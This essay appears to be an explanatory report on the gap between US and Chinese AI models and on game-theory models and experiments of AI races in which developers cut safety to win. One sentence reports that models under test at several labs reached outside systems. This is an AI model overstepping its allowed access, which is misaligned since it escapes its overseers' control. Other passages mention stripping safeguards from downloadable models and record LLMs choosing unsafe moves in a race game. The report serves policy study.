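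The next Chinese models came closer to American ones. Shen (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model*, reported that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, was the first Chinese model to rank in the top three worldwide on a major benchmark. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall performance matched that of an American model from six months earlier, and its cybersecurity performance that of one from four months earlier. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put its cybersecurity lag at four months on short tasks and seven on long ones, compared with the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open models.

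In July Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that it had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap. scaling01 calculated the lag from two indexes and got very different answers. But Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in government cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It turned none of 41 software flaws into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the best American models did so for 20 on average.

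Barry calculated for Epoch AI that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Chinese model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's chosen tests | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
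| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch AI index | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | scaling01, Epoch AI index, forward-looking | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cybersecurity | 6–7 |

The forward-looking estimate is a forecast of how long Chinese models will take to match Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. The shortest estimates in the table come from tests that a developer chose itself and from an index that gives more than half its weight to short coding jobs and AI agent tasks. scaling01 thinks that index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability.

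For released models and general ability, the most defensible estimate of the gap in 2026 is four to eight months. The true gap could be wider, because American companies hold back some of their strongest models, which outsiders can't include in an index. Some well-known figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is different from comparing countries, although most of the best open models are Chinese. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same number from Mozilla for China's open models.

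### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation into why American companies were adopting Chinese AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen found that businesses chose them because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models, and that no American open model could compete at the price.

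For a customer who needs a model to sort support requests, a six-month lead is worth little if the follower's model is good enough and costs less. Williams (2026) warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on the most advanced models could be losing ground for this reason. American politicians have begun to respond to price as well as capability. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

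The chairmen also concluded that much of China's apparent progress came from copying. They cited federal findings that Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train on them. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added them deliberately. If copying explains much of the progress, the gap depends partly on how fast a follower can copy. More effort by the leader would then move both countries forward without necessarily widening the gap.

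Lutnick had argued in 2025 against relying on Chinese AI because it was far behind, whereas the chairmen argued against it partly because it was catching up. The chairmen wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in cybersecurity. These officials reached the same conclusion from opposite views of the gap, so its size probably did not persuade them.

Their main evidence was that in September a Zhipu model had matched Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. That is only slightly less than the six-to-seven-month lag Barry calculated. The chairmen's point about absolute capability is stronger. Once anyone can download a model that builds such attacks and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars, banks and hospitals have to defend themselves against it even if American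 developers are still well ahead.

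## Models in which AI rivals can cut safety to win

Rivals can go faster by spending more or by taking fewer precautions. For example, an AI developer can skip safety tests, and a government can deploy a weapon before its engineers understand it. In the second case, effort means giving up safety for speed, and more of it may harm everyone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can cut safety to win a race to build the first very powerful AI. It concludes that the teams may be safer if they know less about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. The paper was published in a journal in 2016, and many later models of AI races respond to it.

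In the model, each team has a random capability, with every value from 0 to some maximum equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 causes a disaster 30 percent of the time.

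A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The wider the range of capability, the more capability matters compared with haste. If the range is 2, the most capable team possible can take every precaution and still beat any team with a capability below 1, however careless. If the range is close to 0, the winner depends almost entirely on haste.

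### Three levels of knowledge

In the two-team case, *R* is the capability range and *E* is the enmity. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level *s* and each has an even chance of winning. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

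If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*R*. Winning instead of losing is worth *Es* to it. But the team also loses *d* in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. At the best level of safety, the gain equals the loss:

*Es*/*R* = 1/2, so *s* = *R*/(2*E*), up to a maximum of 1.

With an enmity of 1 and a range of 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With the same enmity and a range of 2, both teams choose complete safety.

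**Each team knows only its own capability.** A more capable team can now afford more safety. In equilibrium, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety of *kx*, where *k* is the same for both teams, and its score is (1 − *k*)*x*. Scores are therefore closer together than capabilities, so a cut of *d* overtakes any rival whose capability is higher by up to *d*/(1 − *k*). The probability that the rival is in that band is *d*/((1 − *k*)*R*), and overtaking it is worth *Ekx*. The cut costs *d* whenever the rival is less capable, which has a probability of *x*/*R*. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *Ek* = 1 − *k*, so

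*s* = *x*/(1 + *E*), again up to 1.

With an enmity of 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages two-thirds of the range. Its safety therefore averages 1/3 when the range is 1, which makes the risk 67 percent, and 2/3 when the range is 2, which makes the risk 33 percent.

When all capabilities are public, the leader can guarantee a win only by cutting its safety enough to deter the follower. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the follower could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. The follower would then have almost a one-in-five chance of success, whereas it would gain nothing by letting the leader win. The leader must therefore cut its safety to 0.3, because the follower could then overtake it only with a safety below zero.

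In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5 in this example, the leader could choose a safety of 0.6. The follower could still win with a safety of just under 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because the leader's success would be twice as likely as its own and worth half as much to it.

The average gap between two teams is a third of the range. With an enmity of 1 and a range of 1, the leader's safety therefore averages 1/3, and the risk is 67 percent, the same as with private knowledge. With a range of 2, the average gap is 2/3, but the risk is 42 percent rather than 33. The leader is already completely safe at a gap of 1, so larger gaps don't lower the risk any further to offset the higher risk at small gaps.

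| Enmity | Range | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but public knowledge is sometimes safer than private knowledge. When enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, a leader whose lead is public can double its safety, while a team that knows only its own capability raises its safety by a third. With two teams and any enmity below 1, public knowledge is therefore safer than private knowledge if the range is no larger than the enmity.

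When teams' capabilities span a large range, the order reverses, and public knowledge leads to more risk-taking than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues explain that with private knowledge, the winner takes risks only if its own capability is low, so every other team's capability must be low too. With public knowledge, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close, which is much more likely.

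Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 1, a range of 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, two teams face no risk, but five face a 60 percent risk. Private knowledge can reverse this effect when capability matters a great deal. If the range is 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to need to rush. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that adding firms increases the danger. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

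Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might keep their capabilities secret when enmity is high or capability matters a lot. They add that secrecy can damage trust and make it harder for teams to agree on safer conduct.

### What happens when luck matters

The leader has to respond so strongly to a close rival because the higher score always wins. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, compares this to a cliff. A team just below its rival's score can turn certain defeat into certain victory by cutting safety slightly, so the cut is almost always worth making.

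Without the cliff, a tiny cut in safety raises the chance of winning only slightly. Under the rule derived in the post, a team with an enmity of 0.5 facing an equally safe rival should accept a 1 percent fall in its chance of avoiding disaster only if its chance of winning rises by more than 2 percent.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a version of Armstrong's model with two countries. If one country's score is higher by *L*, its chance of winning is

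1/(1 + exp(−*mL*)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If decisiveness is 0, each country has an even chance whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time if decisiveness is 5, 73 percent if it is 10, and more than 99 percent if it is 50. As decisiveness increases without limit, the result approaches Armstrong's.

Two countries that know they are level show why this matters. If one cuts its safety by *d*, its chance of winning rises by *md*/4, which is worth *Es* for each unit of probability. The cut costs it *d* in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The best level of safety is therefore

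*s* = 2/(*mE*), up to 1.

In Armstrong's model, evenly matched rivals take no precautions. In this model, with an enmity of 1, they are completely safe if decisiveness is 2 or less and choose a safety of 0.2 if decisiveness is 10.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races. In a simulated example with an enmity of 0.9 and a range of 1.44, the two are equally dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, and public knowledge is safer below that. If neither country knows even its own capability, the race is always at least as safe as with private knowledge.

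Luck reduces the danger more under public knowledge because the danger then comes from close rivals. A small cut in safety no longer guarantees either rival victory, so both quickly become more careful as luck matters more. Under private knowledge, much of the danger comes from countries that know they are weak, and a little luck hardly changes their choices.

At a decisiveness of 6, countries still have a strong incentive to cut safety. A lead of 0.1 wins only 65 percent of the time, but a country that drops every precaution beats an equally capable and completely careful rival more than 99 percent of the time. The case for public knowledge therefore does not depend on the race being mostly luck.

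In a summary of their paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that uncertainty about research may explain why leading AI companies regularly published capabilities results and still invested in safety, which Armstrong's model would not predict. They also warn against relying too much on any single model, including their own. In both models, for example, rivals choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot slow down together, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can.

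### The atomic bomb and other weapons

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as an example of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission, and estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and they sharply increased funding for the Manhattan Project.

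The project also took risks. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some remained worried until the first test in 1945.

Fear that Germany would get a bomb first drove much of this haste. Germany never built one, and Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would not have helped the American effort if he had known Germany would fail. Better information might therefore have made the United States more careful. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who noted that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly going to lose the war.

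Their other examples compare public and private knowledge. After Sputnik, the gap in space between the superpowers was small and publicly known, and both raced. Most countries without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and do not try to catch up. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to do the same.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s as their example of a large gap that rivals could not verify. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by credibly revealing its true strength. But the build-up continued after the truth came out in 1961, so information alone might not have been enough. The example also fits the model awkwardly, since a country that builds more missiles is not necessarily building less safe ones.

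### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the models described so far, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. But a losing country might also run dangerous tests during the race or deploy its own version later. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety. The risk of disaster rises with the weight given to the loser.

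For example, consider again the case in which two teams know nothing about capabilities, with an enmity of 1, a range of 1 and no luck. If only the winner's safety matters, each team chooses a safety of 0.5. If both teams' safety matters equally, a team that cuts its own by 0.1 lowers overall safety by only 0.05, so each chooses 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent.

This is the same problem as with pollution, where each country bears only part of the harm it causes. When enmity is below 1, a weak country also has a reason to be careful even if it expects to lose, because it would partly welcome a rival's success, which its own haste could spoil. In the model, this effect is too small to offset the added risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should pay more attention to the most capable countries, and could encourage them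 to be careful by sharing safety knowledge.

### Whether a follower gives up or gambles

In most of the patent races described earlier, a follower slows down as the gap grows. When rivals can cut safety, a follower may instead take more risk. This is partly because a firm in a patent race pays for its research even if it loses. If only the winner can cause a disaster, a follower that drops its precautions faces the consequences only if it wins.

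The follower's choice then depends on how bad losing would be. The table uses Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for two countries that know each other's capabilities, with decisiveness set to 10.

| Enmity | Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% |
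| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 15% |

With an enmity of 1, a country that falls behind becomes more reckless than when it was level, because it considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster. It becomes more careful if enmity is 0.5, since the leader will probably succeed and the follower prefers that to a disaster. The leader becomes safer in both cases, and the overall risk falls.

A follower that gambles on deploying early can also make the overall risk higher than in an even race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that can deploy a risky technology at once or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the follower is not very capable, the follower waits unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly close, it deploys early, and the shared risk would fall if it caught up with the leader.

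A large enough gap can still discourage a follower from racing. The danger in this model comes from a follower that hates to lose and is close enough for a gamble to work. The follower in *Two Ways to the Top* also gambles, but its gamble doesn't endanger anyone else.

### An experiment with safe and unsafe steps

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race of this kind online for money. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, each player chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won £2, and players who tied shared it.

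An unsafe move also paid about 3 pence more than a safe one, whatever the rival did. But it raised the probability that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. This probability was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were unsafe. If the maximum was 60 percent, a winner who had made unsafe moves half the time faced a 30 percent risk. Players could see each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

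Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both were wrong. They expected players to choose the unsafe move less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose it about 56 percent of the time in both versions. They also expected players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, to predict their choices, but they did not. In a version added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time.

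They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. Adjusted for position and the player's own last move, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just made one.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe move by about 26 percent, so followers took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when first-round choices were excluded. A simpler analysis that averaged over all situations found, if anything, slightly more unsafe play by leaders. Because Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their predictions had failed, another experiment would need to confirm them.

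The rules also make it hard to tell whether a follower who played unsafe was trying to catch up or had stopped trying to win. A player who lost the race kept their earnings and faced no risk of a setback, so someone who was sure to lose should have chosen the unsafe move every time for the extra 3 pence. The setback also harmed only the player who caused it, whereas the disasters in the models harm everyone.

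### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), which Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote, reported results from the same game with AI language models as players. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe 22 percent of the time and its Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time. Individual people's play varied widely, while most models kept to a few patterns.

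The models also responded differently to their position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about 85 percent of the time in any position. When Pham and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to act as an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it played unsafe more often when leading than when last. A player that makes more unsafe moves is more likely to be in the lead, so leading did not necessarily make it play unsafe more often.

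Pham and colleagues treat all these results as exploratory, partly because a model can choose a valid move without understanding the race. When they tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Instructions about risk also had a large effect. Changing the executive in the prompt from the most cautious to the most risk-tolerant raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

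## Models in which AI rivals can slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (September 2026), models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, which Armstrong's teams cannot do. Seeing a rival's progress can make both firms slow down, whereas in the 1983 paper Fudenberg co-wrote, seeing a rival's lead makes the follower give up.

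Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety advances at a fixed speed *g*, whatever the firms do. There is no danger until the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. After that, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Development costs nothing, and the firms care about a disaster only because they would lose their profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would slow down more readily.

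A firm's profit is exp(*αA* − *βB*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. In the example here, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is 0.5, the discount rate *r* is 3, and the hazard rate is the same however far capability is ahead of safety. A firm that adds 0.1 to its capability raises its own profit by 22 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10 percent.

### When slowing down pays

If both firms are level with safety, they can race at speed 1, or move at speed 0.5, which keeps pace with safety and avoids all danger.

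A firm that slows to 0.5 while its rival races lowers the growth rate of its profits by 1, which is (1 − *g*)*α*. If the rival slows too, the firm recovers half of that loss, because the rival's progress then reduces its profits more slowly. Slowing together therefore lowers each firm's profit growth rate by only 0.5, or (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). In return, the firms avoid the hazard, so the outcome depends on how the hazard rate compares with these two losses.

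If the hazard rate is below 0.5, the danger is too small to justify even a joint slowdown, and the firms race. A promise to slow down could not last, because a firm that broke it would earn at least as much as in a joint race, whatever the other firm did.

Between 0.5 and 1, a firm wants to slow down only if its rival does. Racing and slowing down are both equilibria, and the firms may end up racing even though both would prefer to slow down.

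Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if the follower never did. Only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, because the more capable firm determines the risk.

In the middle case, the leader's best choice depends on what it expects the follower to do. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.9 and the leader is level with safety and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If both race forever, the leader's future profits are worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit. If the leader keeps pace with safety and the follower does the same after catching up, they are worth 0.370. If the leader keeps pace with safety but the follower catches up and continues racing, they are worth 0.340, and the leader would have done better to race from the start.

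In the cooperative equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead. The follower races until it is level, and both firms then keep pace with safety. This reverses the usual pattern in patent races, where rivals work hardest when they are level. Cooperation works only if the technology has not gone too far ahead of safety, because a leader that would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up prefers to keep racing.

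Faster safety research makes cooperation easier, because firms don't have to slow down as much to stay safe. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.5.

### Racing in secret

AI developers often have stronger models than the ones they have released, so a rival may take some time to notice that a firm has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh model this delay as a fixed observation lag *L*. New capability stays hidden during the lag and starts to earn profits and create danger only afterward.

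A firm that races in secret builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can respond. The rival then races too, but never catches up because both firms have the same top speed. With a lag of 0.27, for example, the lead is 0.13. The cheat's profits are 14 percent higher than if its rival had kept up, and the rival's are 23 percent lower.

Keeping pace with safety forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)), or 0.4. To find out whether cheating is worth more, let *λ* be the hazard rate. The cheat's profits grow at 1.5 while its rival suspects nothing and at 1 once both are racing. Discounting these profits at 3 and allowing for the hazard gives a value of 1/(1.5 + *λ*) if the rival never finds out and 1/(2 + *λ*) if it finds out at once. For a lag of *L*, the value lies between the two:

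1/(1.5 + *λ*) − *u*[1/(1.5 + *λ*) − 1/(2 + *λ*)], where *u* = exp(−(1.5 + *λ*)*L*).

The bracketed term is what the cheater loses if its rival finds out immediately, and *u* reduces that loss as the lag lengthens. Setting the whole expression equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag at which a joint slowdown can last.

| Hazard rate | Value of racing if seen at once | Value of racing if never seen | Longest lag for a joint slowdown |
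|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.417 | 0.526 | No lag is short enough |
| 0.60 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.00 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any lag will do |

When the hazard rate is below 0.5, a firm does better by racing than by slowing down even if its rival sees the racing at once, so better information can't help the firms slow down together. When the rate is 1 or higher, racing is no better than slowing down even if the rival never sees it. Information matters between these two rates, and the less dangerous the technology is, the sooner each firm has to know what the other is doing for both to slow down.

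The time units do not correspond to months or years. At a discount rate of 3, a future profit loses half its value every 0.23 units, and the longest workable lag at a hazard rate of 0.75 is slightly longer than that.

A short lag makes a joint slowdown possible but does not guarantee it, because two firms that expect each other to race will still race. In the 1983 model, a short lag also reduced racing, but only because it made the follower give up.

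The assumption that hidden AI models are harmless is doubtful. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems. Secret racing could therefore cause a disaster before any rival can respond.

### Faster news and trust

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) studies two firms that cannot resume development once they stop. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and only development creates danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. Competition still takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

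Now suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. In the paper's main example, the hazard rate is 1 while either firm is racing, and the discount rate is 0.1. If both firms stop immediately, the outcome is worth 10 times a firm's current rate of profit. If both race forever, it is worth only 1.18 times that rate. A firm that stops first loses ground and stays in danger until its rival learns that it has stopped.

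Even so, stopping first is better than racing forever as long as the news takes less than 15 units of time on average to reach the rival. A disaster would arrive after 1 unit on average, so at a 15-unit delay the rival has only about a 6 percent chance of hearing in time. That is enough because safety is worth so much more than racing. If the news is any slower, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops.

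With faster news, the firms do stop, but each would rather stop second and keep a slightly better product. They may therefore continue past the point where they would stop with perfect information. Fudenberg and Koh prove that once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

All of this assumes that each firm trusts the other to respond sensibly. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that will never stop, whatever it learns. Suppose each firm sees only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. In the same example, three things can happen:

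| Average delay of the news | Result |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Firms that are willing to stop may do so together at once, or may race forever |
| About 0.56 to 2.3 | Both firms always race until a disaster |
| Less than about 0.56 | Stopping first beats racing forever, so the firms no longer always race to disaster |

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make a joint slowdown harder before it makes it easier. When news is slow, a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped must spend a long time in danger, so it may as well stop at the agreed moment. Somewhat faster news shortens this dangerous wait, so each firm prefers to wait for the other and neither stops. When news is very fast, a firm can risk stopping first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

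Faster news never does harm if the firms trust each other enough, which here means that each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop above about 12 percent. If the chance is below about 5 percent, both firms race to disaster however fast the news is. These percentages are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing in this example. They would be higher if firms had less to gain from safety.

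### How strong the incentive to race could be

Neither paper measures how much real AI developers gain from racing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) attempts a rough calculation for three developers. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan calculates that a common rule designed to maximise the developers' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

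Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a developer accepted it. The reductions are absolute, so 1 percent means 0.01. Under the common rule, a month of delay is worth taking if it removes at least 0.25 percent, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing developer requires 8.3 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this, and another 0.50 arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership, in which a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5.

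The 7.5 figure is less reliable than it appears, because Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into making models more capable and then chose the contest strength that would produce that share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other two causes could not explain.

The contest's share of the risk is also uncertain. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it when developers already count all the danger they add closes only 39 percent. The order matters because a developer that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to any reward for speed. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the two figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

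If one developer slowed to the pace of the common rule on its own, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they spend on capability from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. This reduction is only 27 percent of what the common rule achieves. However, each developer in Gan's model chooses one constant pace, so none can slow down on the condition that the others do, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

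Gan also finds that if all developers immediately published everything they learned about capability, they would slow to the common pace without a rule, because nobody could get ahead. Publishing a ranking would not have this effect, since the leader would keep its lead.

### Who has slowed and who is ahead

The papers appeared during a public argument about whether to slow AI down. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and for governments to seek a wider agreement. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House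 Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord sets no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model.

At the end of November, Anthropic announced a slowdown of its own. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve the next one, and will delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Rivals can learn something about Anthropic's speed from this, but nothing about its position. A ranking gives them some information about a company's position, but they can't use it to work out the company's speed. If a company's score has not moved for months, it may have slowed down, tried and failed to improve, or kept a better model to itself.

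In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm needs to learn only that its rival has stopped, and it does not learn how far the rival had got. In the September model, position matters as well, because the leader is supposed to wait while the follower catches up. A shrinking gap can then be a sign that cooperation is working, but someone who saw only the ranking might take it as a reason to speed up.

Repeated measurements of capability can reveal speed, but only if they are precise. In the September example, a firm that races gains 0.5 per unit of time on one that keeps pace with safety. If the measurements could be wrong by 0.1, the difference would take 0.2 units of time to show up, even with no other delay. That is longer than the longest workable lag at a hazard rate of 0.6, which is 0.09.

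## Published comparisons of AI systems

Public evidence of which AI developer is ahead now includes a popular vote, several combined test scores and a few government reports. These are meant mostly for customers and researchers, but rival developers, officials and investors can read them too. The gaps between the leading models are often smaller than the measurement error, and developers decide when outsiders can test a model.

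### Voting for the better answer

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. Arena converts the votes into scores. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64 percent of their contests, and one 10 points ahead about 51 percent. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the list, and scores keep changing as votes arrive.

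For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 under one name and 1069 under the other, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it also means luck alone can move a model several places. Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given the margins of error.

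Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. Arena let developers enter unreleased models under code names, see the scores and publish only the score of the model they released. A developer that tests many versions and keeps the top scorer is selecting partly for luck. In early 2025 the researchers counted 27 such entries from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

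Estimates differ on how much testing several versions raises a score. Singh and colleagues ran simulations, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

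New votes correct for luck, but not for a developer's use of private tests to learn what voters like. LMArena regards learning voters' preferences as real improvement, because a good ranking should help developers find their best model. But Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised for human preference, and Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made this clearer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such votes measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, rather than how well it handles long and consequential work.

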